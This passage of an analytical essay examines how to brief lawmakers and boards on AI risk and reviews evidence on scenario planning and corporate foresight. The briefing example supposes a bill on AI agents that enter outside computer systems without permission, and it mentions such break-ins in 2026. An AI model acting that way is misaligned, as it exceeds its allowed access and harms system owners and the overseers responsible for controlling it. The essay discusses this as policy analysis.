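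In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, who worked on the campaign, wrote that it had briefed more than 70 lawmakers and that roughly one in three had supported the statement. By December 2025 the statement had more than 100 supporters, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The House of Commons and House of Lords have well over 1,400 members between them, so they were fewer than one in ten.

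ControlAI has better evidence of stated concern than the other two organisers because its supporters signed a fixed text. But a legislator who accepts a meeting with a campaign group is probably more receptive than one who ignores the email, and some supporters might have signed without a meeting. Signing also requires little of a legislator. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill on the most powerful models, although the Labour Party had promised binding regulation in its 2024 election manifesto. Miliband's speech at the UN nine months later expressed a similar concern, but a place on the G20's agenda does not bind British companies.

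### What mayors and city officials did with evidence

Nobody knows what the senators, diplomats or parliamentarians would have done without their briefings. In an experiment, researchers can compare officials who received evidence with similar officials who didn't.

In 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues published the best-known study of briefing decision-makers, which covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies on early-childhood programmes, valued larger studies more highly, and changed their expectations after seeing the results. In another, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap measure that had already worked elsewhere. More than a year later, they phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such letters. Attending the session had raised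 the probability of using them by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third.

Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener from the start. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and adjusted for the invited mayors who stayed away. For example, if invitations raised adoption by 4 percentage points and 40% of the invited mayors came, the effect of attending would be 4/0.4 = 10 percentage points. ControlAI could measure its influence the same way, by choosing at random which legislators to contact first.

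Officials may still misread the evidence they receive. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers, many of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how well a development programme worked, saw new results and then revised their estimates. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also took too little account of how uncertain the results were.

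Some arithmetic shows how much the second mistake can matter. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new study finds a rise of 6. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, she should move a fraction w of the way from 2 to 6, where

w = (variance of her own estimate)/(variance of her own estimate + variance of the study's estimate)

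If the study has a standard error of 1, w is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and her new estimate should be 5.2. If the standard error is 4, w is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and her new estimate should be 2.8. An official who ignores the uncertainty arrives at about the same estimate in both cases.

This is consistent with the Brazilian result about larger studies. An official may choose the larger of two studies when offered both, but still rely too heavily on a small study when it is the only one in the briefing.

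Even officials who run their own trials often don't act on the results. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of new or revised messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested message in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which messages they adopted. They adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages, compared with 12% of the new messages.

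The researchers' main explanation is organisational inertia. A city that sends a water bill every month can keep the improved wording without further effort, but someone has to find the money to send a new postcard again. The researchers did not choose at random which trials used existing messages, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap.

In one field experiment, published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received a story, some received expert information, and others received a plainer message. The story and the expert information each raised engagement, such as clicking on links, by roughly 30%, and neither was clearly better. These measures don't show how the legislators later voted.

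### Why AI risk may be different

A Brazilian mayor could read trials that had measured the effect of tax reminder letters, order the letters on his own authority and see the revenue within a year, without having to fight a powerful industry. A senator who wants to restrict advanced AI has no trial of such a law to consult, and couldn't show afterwards that the law had prevented a disaster, even if it had. The senator also needs a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. That September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as part of a "hoax", according to The National.

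The 10-point effect on mayors is therefore a poor guide to how many senators Hinton could persuade in an hour. The effect might be larger in some cases, because many legislators have no settled opinion about AI and their voters are worried. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But changing one senator's mind may have no visible effect if party leaders don't allow a vote.

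The experiments are a better guide for boards. The health insurer's directors can order a monthly recheck of 200 claims without anyone's permission, pay for it easily and see the error rate within weeks. They may also share the bias towards good news. If they hope GPT-6.2 Astra will save money, a successful trial will probably impress them more than an equally informative failure. Before the trial starts, they could write down the error rate at which they would cancel the contract.

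The cities' experience suggests adding that error rate to the quarterly risk report the board already reads, rather than creating a separate AI report. This takes almost no work, so it is worth doing even if the result for cities only partly applies to companies.

### How to write the briefing

Guides to briefing tend to agree on the main points, but the evidence for them varies.

| Advice | Evidence | How strong it is |
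|---|---|---|
| Put the options side by side, with their effects | Officials in an American experiment became more sensitive to a programme's impact | Direct, but not about AI |
| State probabilities as numbers | National security professionals became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information | Direct, but not about AI |
| Explain what each number rests on | Policymakers neglect uncertainty, but this does not show that an explanation cures the problem | Indirect |
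| Start with one specific decision | Brazilian mayors acted after a session on a single measure, but nobody compared it with a vaguer session | Indirect |
| Name someone responsible for the next step | American cities mostly adopted changes that fitted an existing routine | Indirect |
| Show where experts disagree, and why | None of these experiments tested it | Practitioners' advice |

Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell ran the experiment on comparing options. They asked American officials how much various government programmes were worth, and found that the officials did not value a programme proportionately more when it helped many more people. Showing two programmes together made the officials more responsive to the difference, as did converting the total cost into an annual cost per person. An AI briefing could do the same by comparing, for instance, the cost of an extra month of testing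 with the number of customers it delays.

In an experiment, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) found that people who received an assessment were less confident when it gave precise probabilities. Many intelligence analysts fear the opposite, which is partly why they prefer phrases such as "a fair chance". However, participants who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers. The person who writes the briefing should therefore get the figures from a panel rather than make them up.

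A number can still mislead if the briefing doesn't say what it refers to. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports two figures from Sanders's public panel in April. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, while Tegmark told the panel that the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably "a lot higher than 20%". A civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, and Tegmark's figure assumes that governments fail to regulate AI. Both figures are personal judgements, not frequencies from past cases. A briefing for a senator should include the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and explain why the estimates differ.

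Suppose a senator is deciding whether to co-sponsor a bill that would require developers to report, within three days, any incident in which an AI agent enters an outside computer system without permission. Her staff's one-page brief should begin with that question and then list her options, such as supporting the bill, asking for a longer deadline or relying on voluntary reports. For each option, it should give the likely cost to developers and how soon a company under attack would learn of the danger.

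The staff might then report that six forecasters gave a median probability of 70% that another such break-in would become public within a year, with estimates ranging from 40% to 90%. They should add that the forecasters started by counting the incidents of 2026, and that the lowest estimate came from someone who expected developers to fix their test environments.

The page should then separate disagreements that affect the decision from those that don't. Amodei worries about losing control of AI and Delangue about unequal access to it, but a senator persuaded by either could support incident reports. The same disagreement would matter a great deal for a bill restricting who could use the best models, so a briefing on that bill should explain it at length.

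The page should name the aide who will get the bill's text from the committee and give the date by which the senator has to decide. If another computer security bill is already moving through the committee, the aide should find out whether the reporting rule could be added to it.

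## Does foresight improve decisions?

Supporters of foresight often cite decisions that turned out well, but management magazines are unlikely to feature organizations that spent money preparing for a problem that never came. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. The credit union's managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth, and had reduced their dependence on it before it collapsed in 2001. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* finds that the research literature also has many success stories and few rigorous evaluations.

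Researchers have measured whether foresight changes people's judgements, whether it changes their choices, and whether organisations that use it perform better. Most of the experiments concern judgement, which is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about results.

### Confidence and framing

Scenario planners often want people to be less sure of a single view of the future. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share and to give a range around each one. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a student who had expected a market share of 10% to 14% might say 8% to 18%.

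Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, got the opposite result to Schoemaker's. They had psychology undergraduates make fifty-year forecasts of figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results conflict because Schoemaker had no control group and his students knew more about what they were forecasting.

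Neither result shows that the forecasts got better or worse. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow, and nobody can yet check a fifty-year forecast from the 1990s.

Schoemaker attributed his result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that neither their own similar experiment nor the work of Phadnis and colleagues reproduced his result. They add that experiments on scenario planning are extremely rare.

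Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the sensitivity to wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers. Scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. People who have just used an elaborate method may feel better about the result even if the decision is no better.

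Scenario planning can change how people decide without improving their decisions. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies moved towards a more intuitive style after scenario planning. An intuitive style would help an experienced manager in a familiar market more than a director who is new to AI.

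### Experts who changed their minds

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, with participants including chief executives, transport managers and government planners. In the first two workshops, participants judged 16 and 15 possible investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, over the next thirty years. They filled in a questionnaire before and after working through one scenario, then a third time after seeing how other groups had judged the investments in other scenarios.

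Between the first and last questionnaires, experts changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) in the first workshop and 198 of 285 (69%) in the second. These counts include judgements where the expert gave the same advice with a different level of confidence. In the first workshop, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell only from 80% to 73%.

The workshops also had no control group, because the agencies wanted to hear from everyone they had invited. Some people will answer a questionnaire differently a few days later even if nothing has happened in between, especially if it offers seven levels of confidence, as the second one did. If half of the judgements in a control group had also changed, the second workshop would have accounted for only about 20 percentage points of its 69%.

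Average confidence in that workshop hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is complete certainty, because many experts became more confident and others less, and the changes cancelled out. MIT Sloan Management Review wrongly says in its summary for buyers of the article that participants' confidence "never wavered".

The best evidence that the scenarios mattered is that, after working through one, participants who changed their judgements tended to favour the investments their group had found useful in it. In the second workshop, 47% of all changed judgements became more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63% for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. Random changes of mind would not produce this pattern, but the experts had also just seen how their colleagues voted, so some may have been following the group.

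Working through a single scenario can change experts' judgements, but it tends to move them towards whatever suits that scenario. An organisation that shows its directors only one vivid future may therefore mostly be persuading them. The experts who most needed a challenge may have been the hardest to move. Those who were completely certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group. Part of this gap could come from the study's design, since someone who already fully supports an investment can't record any more support for it.

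In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside and choosing the projects later (the most flexible). The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after the experts considered several scenarios. The statistical test treated all 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert made 13 of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

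A flexible plan can also have a lower expected value than full commitment, as the staged contract did in the hospital group's example under the forecasters' probabilities. A workshop that leads directors to prefer the staged contract has therefore improved their decision only if the forecasters were wrong or the group couldn't survive the bad outcome.

### Giving up a strategy that has stopped working

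Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied the actual choices of people playing a business simulation over many rounds. The strategy that worked at first later stopped working. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player had been very successful with the old strategy, yet organisations with a long record of success may find it hardest to see that they need to change.

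The game rewarded switching, so it can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon a strategy that still works. A fairer test would include some games in which the old strategy remains the best. The hospital group would want to know both results before using scenarios to review a contract that was going well.

Scenarios can make some choices worse. In an experiment on production planning, participants who received best-case and worst-case scenarios chose output levels further from the optimum than participants who didn't. They concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure, and so gave too much weight to changes that were often random. The task was short-term and had plenty of past data, so an ordinary forecast would have suited it better. A board could make the same mistake with AI if it read an optimistic scenario the week after a model achieved a record score.

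### The claim of 33% higher profits

An earlier field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in 2001 linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profitability. Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenarios. Rohrbeck and Kum tried to address this problem in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* by surveying multinational European firms in 2008 and comparing the answers with the firms' results in 2015. Their study produced the most widely repeated figure in the field.

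The World Economic Forum (2023) described the study as measuring foresight's impact on performance. Futures Platform, which sells foresight software, says in *The ROI of Strategic Foresight* that businesses focusing on the future can achieve up to 33% higher profitability. Aarhus BSS, the business school where René Rohrbeck then worked, quoted him as saying the study "clearly demonstrates" the benefits of preparing systematically.

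Rohrbeck and Kum first scored how well prepared each firm was. A manager at each firm answered 35 questions about its foresight practices and ten about how complex and unpredictable its business environment was. The practices fell into three groups: noticing changes, working out what they meant, and trying out responses. Rohrbeck and Kum averaged the answers in each group, converted each average to a level from 1 to 4, and took the lowest level as the firm's score for foresight. They scored its need for foresight similarly, but took the higher of the levels for complexity and unpredictability.

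Suppose a firm averages 3.9, 3.2 and 2.9 on the three groups of practices. These round down to levels 3, 3 and 2, so the firm scores 2 overall. If its need is 3, it falls one level short. A slightly higher score on one of the 12 questions in the last group could have raised that average to 3.0 and the firm's rating to fully prepared.

The table gives the results for each kind of firm. The growth figures for firms that fell short come from slides by Rohrbeck (2018).

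| Kind of firm | Foresight compared with need | Profitability, 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | Above | 10% | −6% |
| All firms | | 12% | 25% |

The 33% figure is the relative difference between 16% and 12%, a gap of four percentage points. The claim about market value is even easier to misread. Vigilant firms' market value grew by 75%, which is 200% higher than the average growth of 25%, but Futures Platform reported this as "200% higher market capitalisation". If a vigilant firm and an average firm had each been worth €100 million in 2008, they would have been worth €175 million and €125 million in 2015, so the vigilant firm's value would have been 40% higher.

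Rohrbeck and Kum call the 12% an industry average in one place and a sample average in another. It is probably the sample average, because it almost exactly matches the average of the four groups weighted by size. The 33% may therefore partly reflect which industries the vigilant firms were in. On the measure of profit they used, a telecoms company normally earns much more per euro of sales than a retailer.

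Another comparison avoids this problem by ranking firms within their industries. In 2015, vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth and 24% of the least profitable. This is better evidence than the 33% figure, but it still has several weaknesses.

Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms, but only 135 responded and 83 gave usable answers. They found profit figures for 70 of the 83, and only 42 were listed on a stock exchange and could be included in the analysis of market value. The paper doesn't explain why each of the other 13 was missing from the profit data. Leaving out firms that had failed would make foresight look less valuable than it was if those firms were poorly prepared, and more valuable if they were well prepared.

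The paper treats any percentage difference above 15% as significant, without testing whether chance could explain it. If 40% of all firms were vigilant and vigilance had no effect on profit, the shares of vigilant firms in two random groups of 16 would still differ by more than 15 percentage points over a third of the time. The gap between 63% and 24% is much larger. These percentages may stand for ten firms out of 16 and four out of 17, which would fit the ten successful vigilant firms that the paper describes. If so, a standard exact test gives a probability of about 4% that chance alone would produce so large a gap, just under the usual 5% threshold.

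Another problem is that the most profitable firms in 2008 were on average less prepared than the least profitable ones. Unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because they are partly luck, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a group of firms was four percentage points below its industry's average profitability in 2008, and half of such a gap normally disappears in seven years. The group would gain two points relative to the industry by 2015 even if its foresight had no effect.

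The firms' different starting points matter most for Rohrbeck and Kum's comparison of how firms moved up and down within their industries. Forty percent of the vigilant firms moved up to a better performance group, compared with 9% of the others. But a firm already in the top group can't move up, and more of the unprepared firms started there. There were also only about 20 vigilant firms, so 40% is roughly eight. Regression to the mean can't explain everything, because it would bring weak firms back towards the average but not above it. Rohrbeck and Kum could have separated the effect of vigilance from regression to the mean by comparing vigilant and unprepared firms that had the same profitability in 2008.

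A firm with simple foresight practices counts as vigilant if its environment is calm enough. At least a fifth of the vigilant firms must have been of this kind, because so few firms in the sample had advanced practices. A calm environment may be good for profits whatever the firm does. To show that foresight itself helps, the study would have to compare firms with the same need for foresight but different practices.

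Rohrbeck and Kum have reasonable answers to some of these objections. The managers described their practices seven years before anyone knew the results, so hindsight can't have influenced their answers. The best-prepared firms weren't already ahead in 2008, as they should have been if good management had produced both foresight and profits. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that successful firms saw less need to prepare and later did worse as a result. They also describe cases such as car makers that had technology scouts and moved up in their industry, but they chose cases that fitted the expected pattern and knew how each had turned out.

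They acknowledge that the small sample is an important limitation and recommend repeating the study with more firms. No independent replication seems to have appeared. According to the French business school EDHEC, Rohrbeck has said that the results also apply to Danish companies of all sizes. However, every firm in the study had annual revenue above €100 million.

The neurotic firms, which had more foresight than they seemed to need, had the worst growth in market value. There were probably only about seven of them (16% of 42 firms). But *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* (2012) also discusses the possibility that managers who rely heavily on scenarios neglect problems close at hand, and calls for more research on it. For example, the health insurer's directors could spend an afternoon discussing AI in 2035 and miss this month's errors in claims handling.

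### When managers see the danger and carry on

A good scenario exercise can fail because managers can't bear to act on what they learn from it. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe their largely unsuccessful attempt to help a company they call Beta Co. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) gives more details. The nine senior managers already knew that the company depended too heavily on one product. One said in an interview before the exercise that if nothing changed, "in 10 years from now we won't be here".

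In every scenario, new technology eventually replaced the product, which made the threat clearer. But none of the alternative strategies the managers devised worked in all of them, so the company carried on as before. Hodgkinson and Wright think the managers were protecting themselves from stress. They put off the decision, said it belonged to the board, or exaggerated the strengths of the existing business, and the chief executive's behaviour made this worse.

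Wright and colleagues compare Beta Co with a Scottish whisky bottler. The bottler's managers had mainly wanted to bottle 25% more. During the workshops, they realised that the company was carrying risks that belonged to its suppliers and customers. It was paying for large stocks of bottles and labels, and it rearranged production whenever customers placed late orders. The managers proposed taking over the supply chain for the whole group of companies, and 18 months later a director reported that they had. Wright and colleagues count this as a success because the strategy changed, but they don't show that the new strategy made more money.

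The researchers suggest interviewing managers before an exercise to find out whether it is likely to work. The interviews should show whether managers see serious risks both in carrying on and in changing, whether they think a better option exists, and whether they have time to look for one. Managers who see serious risks either way and don't expect to find a better option are likely to avoid the decision. The theory fits both cases, but the researchers applied it after they knew how each had ended.

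A chief executive can also override everyone else. O'Keefe and Wright's *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* analyses another failure, in which the chief executive's aspirations prevailed despite strong pressure to rethink a fragile strategy. The head of an AI developer who has promised investors a release date could respond to a bad scenario in the same way. A facilitator who learns of such a promise in the interviews might do better to help the managers develop another option before showing them how badly the current plan could fail.

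### Exercise Cygnus

Governments can also ignore what they learn, as Britain did after Exercise Cygnus. Over three days in October 2016, more than 900 people from central government, the health service and local emergency bodies simulated the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise's report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were insufficient for a pandemic that severe, and it listed 22 detailed lessons.

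One problem was that hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients out, but local officials doubted that social care services could support so many people. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged many patients to care homes without testing them for Covid-19. The exercise had not predicted that mistake, but it had given officials more than three years to examine the link between hospitals and care homes.

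The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had failed to act properly on what its exercises had shown. When Covid-19 arrived, officials had finished acting on fewer than half of the lessons from Cygnus. Preparations for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from the work. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy, so for most of the time between the exercise and the report's publication, outsiders couldn't ask what had happened to its recommendations.

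The exercise did lead officials to draft emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which helped ministers prepare the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020. The difference may be that a small team of lawyers could draft a bill by itself, whereas preparing social care required money and the cooperation of many local bodies.

The Inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy concentrated on influenza and coping with widespread infection, and paid too little attention to stopping a virus from spreading. The Cygnus scenario started in the seventh week of a pandemic, too late to practise containment. Acting on every lesson from Cygnus would therefore have left Britain better prepared for Covid-19, but still not well prepared. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing.

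The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, followed by a published report and then a published action plan. It also wanted people from outside government to challenge official assumptions. An AI exercise could follow the same rule. If officials find during the exercise that nobody has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the government should name the minister who will fix this and say when Parliament can check that it has been done.

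### Singapore and Finland

A permanent foresight unit could keep such warnings in front of ministers after an exercise ends. Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s, and the government created its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends parliament a report on the future each term, and the committee responds to it.

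Evaluations of these systems mostly describe how they work. In 2021 the School of International Futures, a British nonprofit, reviewed foresight in several governments, including Singapore and Finland, for the UK Government Office for Science. It identified features these systems share, such as support from senior leaders and training for officials. It could not show that countries with these features made better decisions, because it did not compare their decisions with those of similar countries without them. A 2022 OECD study of Finland found that its foresight system was highly developed but too weakly connected to policymaking.

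The Covid-19 pandemic is weak evidence on whether foresight improves decisions. Singapore, which has a foresight unit, had few deaths from the disease in 2020, but the virus spread through crowded dormitories for migrant workers. The low death rate may owe more to the country's wealth, small territory and experience of the SARS outbreak in 2003 than to the foresight unit.

A foresight unit could make itself easier to evaluate by keeping a dated list of its warnings, including those about events that never happened. For each warning, it could record who received it, what they did and what would have happened under the existing plan. Someone outside the unit could then count the useful warnings, the false alarms and the important events it missed. The list would also show whether ministers ignored good advice or never received it.

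### How to test a mixed panel

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of mixing disciplines on the quality of decisions. Phadnis and colleagues gave each scenario group a similar mix of planners, transport companies and their customers, so they had no unmixed groups for comparison. *Exploring Individual Differences in Scenario Planning Workshops* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) offers a framework for how differences in thinking style may affect a workshop. Thinking style is not the same as professional training, since two economists can think very differently.

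A trial could start with a simulation like the one Healey and Hodgkinson used, in which the researchers know the best choice. The researchers could recruit equal numbers of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and doctors, and randomly assign them to teams of four. Half of the teams would have one member from each profession. The other half would be single-profession teams, with the same number of teams for each profession. Every team would run a simulated hospital group and decide whether to keep its AI supplier, with the same information, facilitator and time.

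The trial should include all four professions among both the mixed teams and the single-profession teams, so that the only systematic difference is how the professions are combined. If the researchers compared mixed teams only with teams of engineers, they couldn't tell whether a benefit came from the mixture or just from having a doctor. Some teams of each kind should also decide without the scenario workshop, to show whether it adds anything. Keeping the old supplier should be the right choice in half of the games.

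The researchers would have to compare teams rather than individuals, because people in the same workshop influence each other. Derbyshire and colleagues stress choosing the right unit for such experiments, and using teams makes the trial expensive. If 40% of single-profession teams choose well, the trial would need about 95 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60% in mixed teams, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase to 50% would take about 385 of each. If the effect were as small as the average correlation of 0.04 in studies of working teams, the trial would need roughly 2,450 teams of each kind, or nearly 20,000 people.

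A trial of realistic size could therefore detect only a large benefit. Such a trial would still be useful to a board, which has little reason to pay advisers from four professions for a tiny improvement. If researchers found a large effect in the simulation, they could repeat the comparison with real hospital groups about to sign AI contracts. They would record each board's preferred option before the workshop and the contract it signed afterwards. Two years later, assessors who didn't know which kind of panel had advised each board could measure the errors in patients' records, the money saved and the cost of leaving any contract that had gone wrong.
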